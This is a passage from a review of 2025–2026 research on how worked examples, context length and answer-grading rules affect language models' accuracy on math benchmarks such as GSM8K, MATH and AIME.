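### Errors caused by length alone

A long prompt could lower accuracy because the model fails to find the relevant information or because irrelevant text interferes with its answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length lowers accuracy even without these problems.

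They took short tasks that the models could mostly do and split each one in two. For GSM8K, the first part held the facts of the problem and some written reasoning, and the second held the question. They then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the parts, about the length of 100 nine-step worked examples or four R1 traces with their answers.

To check that a model could still find the first part, they had it copy out both parts word for word and counted a single wrong character as a failure. They tested this separately from the solving, which required no copying.

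Their main models were two small open models trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With essays as filler, solving accuracy fell much faster than copying accuracy in most cases. At 7,500 tokens, Mistral copied GSM8K problems slightly more reliably than it did without filler, but its solving accuracy had fallen from 70.6% to 43.4%. Llama on GSM8K was an exception at that length, with copying accuracy falling by 6.9 points and solving accuracy by 5.4.

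The essays might still have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In another version, they masked the filler, which blocked the model from using those tokens. With masking, the model works from the same text as in the short prompt, but the first part is 30,000 positions further from the question. Finally, they put the spaces before the whole problem, so its two parts stayed together. The table shows how much GSM8K accuracy changed with 30,000 tokens, compared with no filler.

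| Filler | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between the two parts | −12.3 points | −34.2 points |
| Spaces between the two parts | −7.0 points | −30.0 points |
| Masked tokens between the two parts | −19.6 points | −15.1 points |
| Spaces before both parts | −7.1 points | −7.9 points |

Every version lowered accuracy, which supports the claim that length alone does harm. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers ran each experiment only once and some of the losses didn't grow steadily with length. With spaces between the two parts, Mistral lost 20 points at 3,750 tokens but only 12 at 7,500. Its window is also only about 32,000 tokens, so the longest prompts nearly filled it.

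The last row is the most relevant to worked examples, because examples normally come before a question in one piece. Both models lost between 7 and 8 points in that row. The comparison is imperfect because worked examples, unlike blank spaces, can help. A long set of examples would have to raise these models' accuracy by about 7 to 8 points just to make up for its length.

Larger commercial models held up better. Du and colleagues tested three of them on GSM8K with spaces between the two parts.

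| Model | No filler | Change at 7,500 tokens | Change at 15,000 | Change at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.3% | −3.8 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 83.2% | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |

GPT-4o lost as much at 7,500 tokens as at 30,000, and Gemini improved at every length, so the harm did not simply grow with the number of tokens. The Claude results need some caution because the paper gives the version as 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another. Claude's figures on two unrelated tasks, adding variables and writing code, also match each other at every length, which looks like a copying error.

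If length is the problem, shortening the prompt before the model solves anything should help. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant text from a long prompt, then gave it a new prompt containing only that text and the question. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. A cheat sheet also shortens the prompt before the model starts on the question, but by summarizing the long text instead of copying the relevant parts exactly.

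All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the numbers should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Anthropic still warns, in documentation that covers Claude Fable 5.2, that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot. It gives no figures for the size of the loss.

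## Models that do as well without examples (2025–2026)

Honda and colleagues saw no clear benefit from increasing the number of math examples from eight to 400. Their comparison started at eight, so it can't show whether the first eight helped. Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested that in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (June 2025). They ran instruction-tuned models on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, with and without worked examples. The models included Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion, Ministral 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2.

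Every prompt, with or without examples, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The comparison therefore measures what examples add to a prompt that already has good instructions. The researchers ran each prompt once.

### Two rules for finding the answer

The first GSM8K results seemed to favour examples. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the software that marked the answers. Common test programs, including OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, take the last number in the output as the model's answer, so they take the wrong number if a model puts its answer in a box and then writes other numbers.

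Suppose the question is how many rolls a baker has left after making 48 and selling 3 bags of 12. A model might write, "The bags hold 36 rolls, so `\boxed{12}` rolls are left. Check: 12 + 36 = 48." A program that takes the last number as the answer reads 48 and marks the response wrong, while one that reads the boxed number marks it right. The worked examples by Wei and colleagues end with "So the answer is" and a number. A model that copies this ending usually finishes on its answer, so a program that takes the last number grades it correctly.

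Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box. The table shows how this affected the scores of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 72B.

| Test and prompt | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 examples | 95.75% | 90.52% |
| GSM8K, no examples, last number | 91.58% | 84.69% |
| GSM8K, no examples, number in the box | 95.83% | 90.27% |
| MATH, 8 examples | 81.30% | 75.82% |
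| MATH, no examples | 81.64% | 70.60% |

Eight examples appeared to add about four points to the instruction-tuned model's GSM8K score under the old rule, but the model scored one problem higher without examples under the new rule.

The researchers also blanked out parts of the examples while still scoring by the last number. Accuracy fell as they removed more, but examples containing only filler and the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped. The benefit disappeared only when they removed that phrase too, so most of it came from the ending.

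Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found a more extreme case. They drew random examples from the GSM8K training set, where each solution ends with four hash marks and the answer. They scored each of the model's solutions twice, once by searching the output for that pattern and once by prompting the model to restate its final answer as a single number. The scores here are for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over ten runs.

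| Examples | Hash-mark pattern | Restated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

With fifteen extra examples, the model got slightly worse at the mathematics. The 78-point rise in the middle column came only from the model getting better at copying the hash marks. An instruction about the format had the same effect with far less text, raising the one-example score under the first rule from 3.0% to 83.3%.

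With no examples, this model scored 88.6% on the bare question and 90.9% with the instruction "Let's think step by step", better than any row of the table. Mathstral 7B, a model with extra training in mathematics, scored 83.8% on the bare question and at most 74.2% with examples from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 67.3% on the bare question to as much as 80.3% with examples, but it scored 81.4% with the instruction alone.

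### Better examples and more of them

The eight simple examples from 2022 may just have been a poor choice for 2025 models, so Cheng and colleagues tried seven other ways of choosing eight from the training sets. One picked examples at random, one by how close they were in meaning to the question (TopK), and one by number of steps, as Fu and colleagues had done. Two more, Fast VoteK and MMR, also favoured examples that differed from one another, and the last two, DPP and EXPLORA, evaluated whole sets together. From then on, the researchers used the corrected scoring for every prompt.

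Prompts with examples usually did no better than the instruction alone, and often did worse. Changing the number of examples made little difference. On GSM8K, four or six examples with many steps beat the prompt without examples on two models, but only by about 0.2 points, or fewer than three problems. On MATH, Qwen2.5 72B still got almost a fifth of the problems wrong, so better prompts could have helped, but nearly every set of retrieved examples lowered accuracy.

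The solutions in the training sets might also have been too simple for these models, so Cheng and colleagues had two stronger models write new ones. They used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model from the developer of Qwen2.5. In one problem, Kalinda adds 4 pieces a minute to a 360-piece puzzle while her mother adds half as many. R1 works out the mother's rate, then writes "Wait, let me make sure I read that correctly" and goes back over the question. The researchers wanted to see whether the Qwen2.5 models would copy this kind of checking.

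The new examples generally worked better than the traditional eight, and Qwen2.5 72B scored slightly higher on MATH with six examples generated by Qwen2.5-Max than with none. Otherwise, the instruction alone worked about as well or better, with a much shorter prompt.

Pushkin and colleagues got slightly better results with examples that each model had written itself. Sixteen of these, produced with "Let's think step by step", raised Llama's score from 81.4% to 84.4%. Qwen2.5 gained less than a point, and Mathstral still did best with no examples. Textbook-style examples therefore seem to help less partly because their style leads a model to write solutions differently than it normally would.

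### Whether models use the content

Cheng and colleagues then damaged the examples by replacing a random half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings, the three Qwen2.5 models they tested lost little accuracy, and the 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. By contrast, text-davinci-002 lost 25 points in the 2022 test with scrambled steps.

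They concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that these models did not need the examples on these problems. Intact examples had barely improved the results, so there was almost no gain to lose when noise was added. An attention map, which shows how heavily a model draws on each earlier token, also showed little weight on the examples. But the map in the main text covers only one problem and one small component of the last layer, and earlier layers may already have passed on information from the examples.

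Other evidence suggests that the examples do have an effect. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong in both cases. The examples turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones. If the model had ignored the examples, its answers would not have changed. It may still not have learned anything from them, since any change to a prompt can change the solution.

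Models also copy the form of the examples closely. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer to GSM8K questions. Still, 43.7% of replies were longer than 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning. With five answer-only examples in the prompt, 4.0% of replies were that long, and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

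A model can also use the content of the examples if it has no other way to find the answer. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes a test with altered rules of arithmetic, which the model has to work out from the examples. On questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.0% with no examples and 44.1% with 512.

### Models that still gained

Three of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested did clearly better with examples, even with the corrected scoring. They were Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, both from 2023, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B.

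Size alone does not determine which models need examples. Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them, while Qwen 7B, an older model from the same developer with more than four times as many weights, needed them. Llama 3.2 3B, which is less than half the size of Llama 2 7B, also did not need examples.

This removes most of the conflict with the 2022 results, in which eight examples worked better than the instruction on GPT-3 and PaLM, because those models resembled Llama 2 more than Qwen2.5.

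Cheng and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models from 2024 onwards score higher without examples than with them. They define such models as strong, so their claim that strong models don't benefit from examples is true by definition.

A few later results favor worked examples. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the best GSM8K score for any combination of model and prompt was 81.9%, by Qwen3 8B with worked examples. However, this is only the top result among many combinations, on 238 problems. It is also lower than the 88.6% that the older Qwen2.5 7B scored when given only the question in tests by Pushkin and colleagues, so something else in the setup may have lowered the scores.

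### Better training or remembered problems

Cheng and colleagues think that newer models have seen so many written solutions in training that they no longer need one in the prompt. Ariel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their 29 models gave long replies to almost every GSM8K question when the prompt didn't mention showing work. In 2022, worked examples helped mainly by getting models to write out their steps.

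The two versions of Qwen2.5 72B allow a more direct comparison, because the instruction-tuned version is the base version with further training. On MATH, eight examples raised the base model's score by 5.2 points and lowered the instruction-tuned model's by 0.3. The further training seems to provide the same benefit as the examples. Part of that benefit was probably more orderly output, since Cheng and colleagues found that base models often repeated themselves or invented follow-up questions.

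Another possible explanation is contamination, since a model that remembers a test problem from its training doesn't need an example of a similar one. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave base models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5 7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 21.2% of cases, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a version with extra math training, in 54.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. None of the three models completed any problem from a set released in May 2025, after the models came out.

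A model can produce some of these matches without having memorized the problem, because the end of a problem can be easy to guess. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, repeated the test on instruction-tuned models and discounted the problems that models from other families could also complete. When near matches were counted as well as exact ones, Qwen2.5 7B still appeared to recall 11.4% of MATH-500, compared with at most 1.6% for the five models from outside the Qwen2.5 family.

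Memorization has therefore probably raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 appears to recall about a tenth of the problems in the set. Llama 3.1 8B, which showed few signs of recall, also did as well on GSM8K without examples as with them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because neither Wu nor Anand tested GSM8K, and Anand warns that a model can benefit from having seen a problem even if it can't recite it.

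The best check would be to repeat the comparison on problems newer than the models. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) comes fairly close by using altered versions of grade-school problems in many languages. Eight examples raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, by 0.8 points on the original problems and by more than 5 on versions with irrelevant facts added. The gain on versions with changed numbers fell between these two. Examples may have helped less on the originals because the model had memorized those problems, or because the altered ones were harder and left more room to improve. The researchers tried examples only on this model because the others often did worse with them.

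### Base models

Developers still use worked examples when they test base models to find out what the initial training has achieved.

The number of examples has hardly changed since 2022. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results with eight examples on GSM8K and four on MATH, although the model has a context window of a million tokens. NVIDIA also used four, on MATH in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and on MATH-500 in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Yandex used five examples with long solutions on MATH-500 in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on its open base model.

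| Base model | Test | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GSM8K | 8 | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MATH | 4 | 64.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | MATH | 4 | 84.84% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | MATH-500 | 4 | 81.56% |
| AliceAI-Foundation | MATH-500 | 5, long | 91.1% |

These scores are a poor basis for ranking the models, because each developer chose its own examples and grading. Yandex also used its five long examples to test DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller version of DeepSeek's model, which scored 80.7% on MATH-500. DeepSeek reported 57.4% for the same model on MATH. MATH-500 is a representative sample of the MATH test, so the choice of problems can't explain much of the 23-point gap. Most of it must come from the examples and the grading, which Yandex had another language model do. Nemotron 3 Super, however, scored about 85% in both companies' tests.

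Yandex varied the length of the example solutions in its MATH-500 prompts and found that longer ones generally raised accuracy, though not equally for every model. This agrees with what Fu and colleagues found in 2022 with nine-step solutions. Yandex then chose examples that gave consistently strong results on several models, so its scores show roughly what a base model can do with a good prompt rather than a typical one.

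Unsuitable examples can distort a base model's score just as badly. The developers of the small model Limite 1B used MATH-style examples for every math test they ran. In *Limite 1B* (2026), the base model scores 80.52% on GSM8K, while a later version scores only 63.46% despite doing better on AIME. The developers suspect that the examples were a poor fit for GSM8K and that the later version was more sensitive to the mismatch.

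On harder problems, Yandex gave models only the question, without examples. Its researchers found that examples can limit how long a model reasons, which matters most when a problem needs more steps than the examples show. They let the models make many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@*k* for *k* attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, AliceAI-Foundation solved 29 of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 (96.7%). Pass@*k* can be high even when most attempts fail, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32.

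The report also gives single-attempt scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with one worked example and with none. AliceAI-Foundation rose from 50.5% with the example to 60.4% without it, while Nemotron 3 Super fell from 50.4% to 34.7%. The sampling settings differed between the two tests, so the example may not account for the whole change in either model. AliceAI-Foundation's training ended with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and software tool use, which may be why it did not need an example. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 38.1% on LiveCodeBench with the example, scored close to zero on Yandex's reasoning tests without one.

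## Examples that lower accuracy (2025–2026)

For most instruction-tuned models of 2025, worked examples made little difference to math scores once the instructions were good, but some reasoning models did clearly worse with them. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1 was sensitive to its prompt and performed worse with few-shot prompts. It therefore tested R1 on the questions alone, as Wang, Liang and colleagues note in *From Harm to Help*.

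### What developers advise

OpenAI gives milder advice for its own reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini. Its guide *Reasoning best practices* recommends starting without examples and adding a few if the output has to meet more complex requirements. The examples have to match the instructions closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. The guide also says that telling these models to think step by step is unnecessary and can sometimes make them perform worse. In 2022, the same instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-3's score on GSM8K.

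OpenAI's other guides are less specific. *Prompt engineering*, whose code samples use GPT-5.5, suggests using a handful of varied examples to steer a model to a new task, such as labelling product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. *Using GPT-6.2* covers writing style, coding and finishing long tasks, but has no advice on worked examples.

Anthropic is more favourable to examples. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and other current models, describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of the output. According to Anthropic, a few good examples also improve accuracy, provided they vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. An older Anthropic page recommended three to five examples and added, "More examples = better performance". The current advice on examples no longer includes that line.

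Google's *Prompt design strategies*, its guide for Gemini, recommends always including examples and says users can drop the instructions if the examples are clear enough. But Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says users should always include clear instructions, because a model may otherwise pick up the wrong pattern. Both guides warn that too many examples can cause overfitting, which here means that the response follows the examples too closely.

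Much of the disagreement comes from what the examples are meant to do. In one of Google's illustrations, the model chooses the better of two explanations of how snow forms. Without examples, it picks the longer one because it has more detail. After two examples in which the shorter explanation is preferred, it picks the shorter one. This suits a user who wants brief answers. In mathematics, however, a model that follows the pattern of the examples when it conflicts with the content of the question is wrong. Google separately advises care with math and logic problems.

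### One to three traces from DeepSeek-R1

Ordinary worked examples might lower reasoning models' accuracy only because they are short. A model that normally writes thousands of tokens may write less after seeing solutions of three or four lines. Wang and colleagues tested this by using R1's own reasoning traces as worked examples.

They gave these traces to five reasoning models: three sizes of Qwen3 and two smaller models (7 and 32 billion weights) that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The examples came from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of about 114,000 problems in math, science, programming and puzzles. For each test question, a search program retrieved the problems closest in meaning, to give the examples the best chance of helping.

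All five models did worse. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. A 6-point loss on AIME is only about two of the 30 problems, which could be chance for a single model. Chance is much less likely to lower the scores of all five models on both tests, and a 35-point loss is more than ten problems.

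The accuracy drops are most surprising in the two models that imitate R1, because DeepSeek had trained them on traces of the same kind. Some theories describe in-context learning as temporary training that happens as the model reads its prompt. If these theories are right, a few more R1 traces should have acted like a little more of the same training and done no harm.

Some of the loss with three examples may have come from replies running out of room, since three average traces left only about 11,000 tokens of context. One trace left about 25,000, so this is less likely to explain the loss with a single example. Length alone can also lower accuracy, as Du and colleagues had found with blank filler. A comparison with filler of the same length would have shown how much of the harm came from the traces' content.

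### Two places where an example can do harm

Wang and colleagues write the probability that a reasoning model produces a particular trace and answer as

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Here x is the question, D is the set of examples, z is the trace and y is the answer. D appears in both factors on the right, so the examples can damage the trace, the answer or both.

To separate the example's effect on the trace from its effect on the answering stage, Wang and colleagues had a model write its trace with an example in the prompt. They then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and the trace. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, so the example had been lowering accuracy partly at the answering stage. Accuracy was still lower than with no example, which suggests that the example had also made the trace worse.

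### Copying from a look-alike problem

Wang and colleagues then read the models' solutions and identified two causes. First, a model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies its steps.

In their main case, an AIME question, the task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also used the digits 1 to 8, but the task was to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The model adopted this idea and concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues object that it ignored the actual conditions, which are that the last digit must be even and the difference between the two sums must be a multiple of 11.

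The case is weaker than it looks, because 18 is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even. Four different digits from 1 to 8 add up to at least 10 and at most 26, so the difference is no more than 16. It must also be a multiple of 11, and the only even multiple in that range is 0, so both sums are 18. The copied step was therefore true, but the model had not shown why. Forgetting that the number must also be even would be a real error, because only 2,304 of the 4,608 numbers divisible by 11 are even.

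### Missing the method

The second cause is that a model fails to apply the useful part of an example. In another AIME problem, eight people sit in a row of sixteen chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides, and the solver must count the possible sets of occupied chairs. The retrieved example turned a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs. The same method works for the chairs if the solver lists forbidden groups of three. The model made no such list and worked as if no two people could sit next to each other.

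That mistake changes the answer completely. The correct rule allows 2,907 sets of chairs, while the stricter one allows only nine.

Wang and colleagues found similar failures in science. In one question, the model had to work out how much more likely one planet was than another to pass in front of its star. The solution took two linked steps, but the model used only part of the argument and answered 3 instead of about 1.65.

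The two causes overlap. In the chair problem, the model arguably copied the rule about pairs from the example, which would make it a case of the first cause too. The evidence consists of individual cases, so it doesn't show how common either cause is. A model can misread a rule about chairs without any example in its prompt, so a fair test would check whether the mistake disappears when the example is removed.

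### Extracting an insight and removing the example

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, called Insight-to-Solve, keeps the example's solution away from the model while it solves the new problem. It has three steps:

1. The model compares the example question with the new question, without solving the new one.
2. It reads the example's solution and lists the strategies that are likely to carry over.
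3. It solves the new question with the comparison and the list in its prompt, but without the example's solution.

The prompt for the last step gives the model no finished steps to copy. It still contains the example question, so the model could in principle confuse the two questions. The list of strategies resembles the cheat sheets of Honda and colleagues, except that the model writes a new list for each question. A longer version, Insight-to-Solve+, also has the model check its own trace for errors and revise it up to three times.

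On AIME 2025, the shorter method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34.0% to 48.0%, or about four more problems out of 30. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained only 2.7 percentage points.

The new method calls GPT-4.1 several times for each question but is compared with a single direct attempt, so the extra computation could account for some of the gain. For three open models, Wang and colleagues also tried using extra computation without any example, either by taking the most common of several answers or by having the model revise its own solution. The table gives AIME 2025 accuracy, averaged over five runs. The first two models imitate R1.

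| Method | Uses an example | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 14B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | No | 42.00% | 50.00% | 35.96% |
| Most common of 3 answers | No | 46.66% | 51.33% | 39.33% |
| Self-revision | No | 45.34% | 56.67% | 34.66% |
| Insight-to-Solve | Yes | 48.00% | 54.00% | 41.32% |
| Insight-to-Solve+ | Yes | 51.33% | 60.00% | 42.65% |
| Most common of 32 answers | No | 52.00% | 62.00% | 44.66% |

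Insight-to-Solve beat the vote among three answers by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on a test of this size. The vote among 32 answers beat the longer version on all three models. So the method prevents the harm that a raw trace causes, but most of its gain over a direct attempt could have come from extra computation without any example.

### Three examples and three different results

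R1 traces are unusually long, and AIME is a small test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used shorter examples and a larger test in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They mainly studied software in which a language model improves its own prompts by reviewing its earlier attempts. For comparison, they also tested a plain instruction to solve the problem step by step and a prompt with three worked examples.

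The researchers used 100 of the MATH-500 problems as a source of examples and 200 as the test. Each model attempted each of the 100 problems five times. For each test question, the researchers randomly picked three of the model's own correct solutions as examples, so the examples were in its own style and at the right level of difficulty. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Model | No examples | 3 examples | Change in points |
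|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 79.8% | −3.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7% | 77.9% | +10.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.5% | 68.1% | −19.4 |

Qwen's loss is about seven problems out of 200 and could be due to chance. The other two changes are too large to be due to chance, and they go in opposite directions even though the three models are similar in size. Knowing that a model is recent and small is therefore not enough to predict how three examples will affect its accuracy.

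### Whether Gemma gained more than format

Gemma often did not follow the instruction to put its final answer in a box, and the grading program marked those answers wrong. Gemma may therefore be a less clear case of examples helping a 2026 model than it seems.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this mattered for one of the prompt-writing methods, TF-GRPO, which has the model compare its good and bad attempts and write short lessons to add to the prompt. The researchers had a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, extract the final answer from each response marked wrong. The 91.1% in the table is their reported score with the lessons, 92.6%, minus their reported gain of 1.5 points.

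| Prompt for Gemma 4 E4B | Ordinary marking | Better answer extraction |
|---|---|---|
| No examples or lessons | 67.7% | 91.1% |
| Lessons from TF-GRPO | 73.8% | 92.6% |
| 3 worked examples | 77.9% | Not tested |

With the plain prompt, Gemma solved about 91% of the problems, but formatting lowered its score by more than 23 points. The lessons seemed to add 6.1 points, but better marking reduced that gain to 1.5 points.

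Zhang and colleagues did not mark the three-example responses again, so the exact share of that gain due to format is unknown. Format must account for at least some of it, because Gemma already solved 91.1% of the problems and could improve by at most 8.9 points, yet the examples raised its score by 10.2. The examples may have made Gemma slightly worse at the mathematics while making its answers easier for the program to find, as Pushkin and colleagues observed in Qwen2.5 7B.

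### Answering the example instead of the question

Ministral's loss has a different cause. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes solved one of the example problems again and gave that answer.

The researchers discovered this with a second set of examples, which lowered accuracy far more. These came from problems that the model had solved on some attempts and failed on others. Solutions to such problems tend to be longer, and prompts with three of them averaged 11,112 tokens. The researchers also retrieved the examples most similar to each test question instead of picking them at random. The last column of the table shows the answers that were neither correct nor a match for an example.

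| Examples in Ministral's prompt | Average prompt tokens | Correct | Wrong, matching an example's answer | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | – | 12.5% |
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 longer, retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| 3 longer, retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% | 9.2% |

With three long examples, 64.3% of Ministral's outputs matched an example's answer. Other errors were no more common than without examples, so answering the wrong problem explains the whole drop in accuracy. With the shorter prompts, it explains most of the drop. A few matches may be coincidences, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers.

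One long example lowered accuracy as much as three short ones of about the same total length. This suggests that the drop came mainly from the amount of text, not the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a long prompt makes it harder for the model to attend to the question at the end. The retrieved problems may have made this worse because they looked more like the question than random ones did. Since 11,112 tokens is only about a hundredth of the largest windows of 2026, an example can seriously lower accuracy long before the window is full.

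Gemma's accuracy did not collapse in this way. With the three longer examples it scored 74.1%, somewhat less than with three random ones but more than with none.

Replacing the examples with three short lessons, picked at random from those TF-GRPO had generated, brought Ministral back to 87.4%, almost exactly its score without examples. The lessons contained no second problem for the model to solve by mistake. The Ministral result agrees with Insight-to-Solve, in which removing the example's solution prevented the harm but added little benefit. On Gemma, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 69.7%, probably because the lessons showed less clearly than the examples where to put the answer.

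Separating the examples from the question more clearly may also help. Anthropic recommends putting each example between labelled tags so that Claude can distinguish examples from instructions. The tags add only a few tokens, so they would be easy to test on a model like Ministral.

### Repeating a perfect example

The longer examples that Zhang and colleagues gave Ministral also differed from the shorter ones in difficulty. To separate the effects of quality and length, they ran another experiment with the best example they could make for each question.

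They had a language model rewrite MATH-500 problems so that each new version used the same line of reasoning as the original. They checked the answers by majority vote and dropped any rewrite that was nearly identical to the original or had the same final answer, which left 318 pairs. The prompt for each original problem included the rewritten version with a worked solution. Because the two answers differed, a model that copied the answer from the example would always be wrong.

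This single example helped a good deal, and it worked better than both the plain instruction and a prompt with examples from unrelated problems. A worked example can therefore still improve a recent model's results if it shows the method the question needs. Such an example is hard to obtain in practice, though, because the researchers made each one from the test problem and its known solution.

They then lengthened the prompt in two ways, either repeating the same good example or adding examples from unrelated problems. In both versions, accuracy at first rose further. As the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell until it was lower than with one good example, with unrelated examples, or with no examples.

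The version with repetition is more informative because every added token came from an example known to be useful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length alone is enough to push accuracy below the starting point. But the drop could instead come from the repetition itself, because repeating a solution many times makes the model more likely to write it again, and its answer is always wrong for the real question. Blank filler of the same length, like that of Du and colleagues, would not have this effect. The version with unrelated examples has less of this problem, but its extra text is also less useful. Both curves still support the practical conclusion that a good example can be worth including once and harmful in bulk.

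### Correct examples that hurt

Examples can lower accuracy even without long traces or confusing prompts. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested short examples that were correct in every detail but differed slightly from the questions the model had to answer.

They distinguish between a correct example and a useful one. An example is correct if its answer is right. Its usefulness depends on the rest of the prompt and on the questions that follow:

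usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong with sixteen examples and 28% wrong after one is removed, the usefulness of that example is −2 percentage points, even if it contains no mistake.

For the math test, the example problems included unnecessary numbers. One original problem starts with 4 marbles, adds 7 more and asks for the total. The altered version also gives the weight of the marbles, 50 kg at first and 100 kg at the end. The question and the worked solution stay the same. The test questions had no such additions.

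Qiu and colleagues gave the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 sixteen examples each and altered none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. The problems came from PROBLEMATHIC, which contains simple and complex word problems, and the results are averages of ten runs. On the simple problems, the 7B and 70B models both lost accuracy noticeably as the share of altered examples rose, so using a larger model did not reliably prevent the decline. On the complex problems, only the 7B model showed a clear decline. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the simple problems depend less on reasoning than on following the format and ignoring irrelevant numbers, which would explain why model size mattered so little there.

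The researchers did not run the math test on newer models, but their other tests suggest that the problem shrinks as models improve. In one test, the models judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The researchers changed the meaning of the example sentences and corrected the labels to match. For instance, they changed "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" it. The table gives accuracy on unchanged sentences.

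| Model | No examples | 32 original examples | 32 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Llama 2 7B scored 85.6% when plain facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced the altered sentences. These irrelevant examples did much less harm than correct ones that resembled the test sentences. This fits the R1 experiment, in which problems that looked like the question misled the models.

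Altered examples can still be better than none. On difficult logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.0% with eight original examples, 69.7% with eight that contained distracting facts, and 58.3% without examples. The math test also measured Llama 2's decline relative to clean examples, so it doesn't show that the model would have done better without any examples.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the examples do harm because a model uses them to infer what the questions look like and which details matter, as well as which task to do. In the theorem by Hu and colleagues, correct examples reduce the error if the new question comes from the same source as the examples. The altered examples are still correct, but they don't meet that condition.

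### Recognising the harm in a model's output

When examples lower the score, the model's outputs often show what went wrong. The table lists four signs and a way to check each one.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reply stops in the middle of a solution | The examples left too little room, or made the model write more | Compare the length of the reply with the limit |
| The reply solves another problem | The model answered one of the examples | Compare the wrong answers with the examples' answers |
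| The reply contains numbers or phrases that are in an example but not in the question | The model copied steps | Find the shared text and test whether the step is valid for the question |
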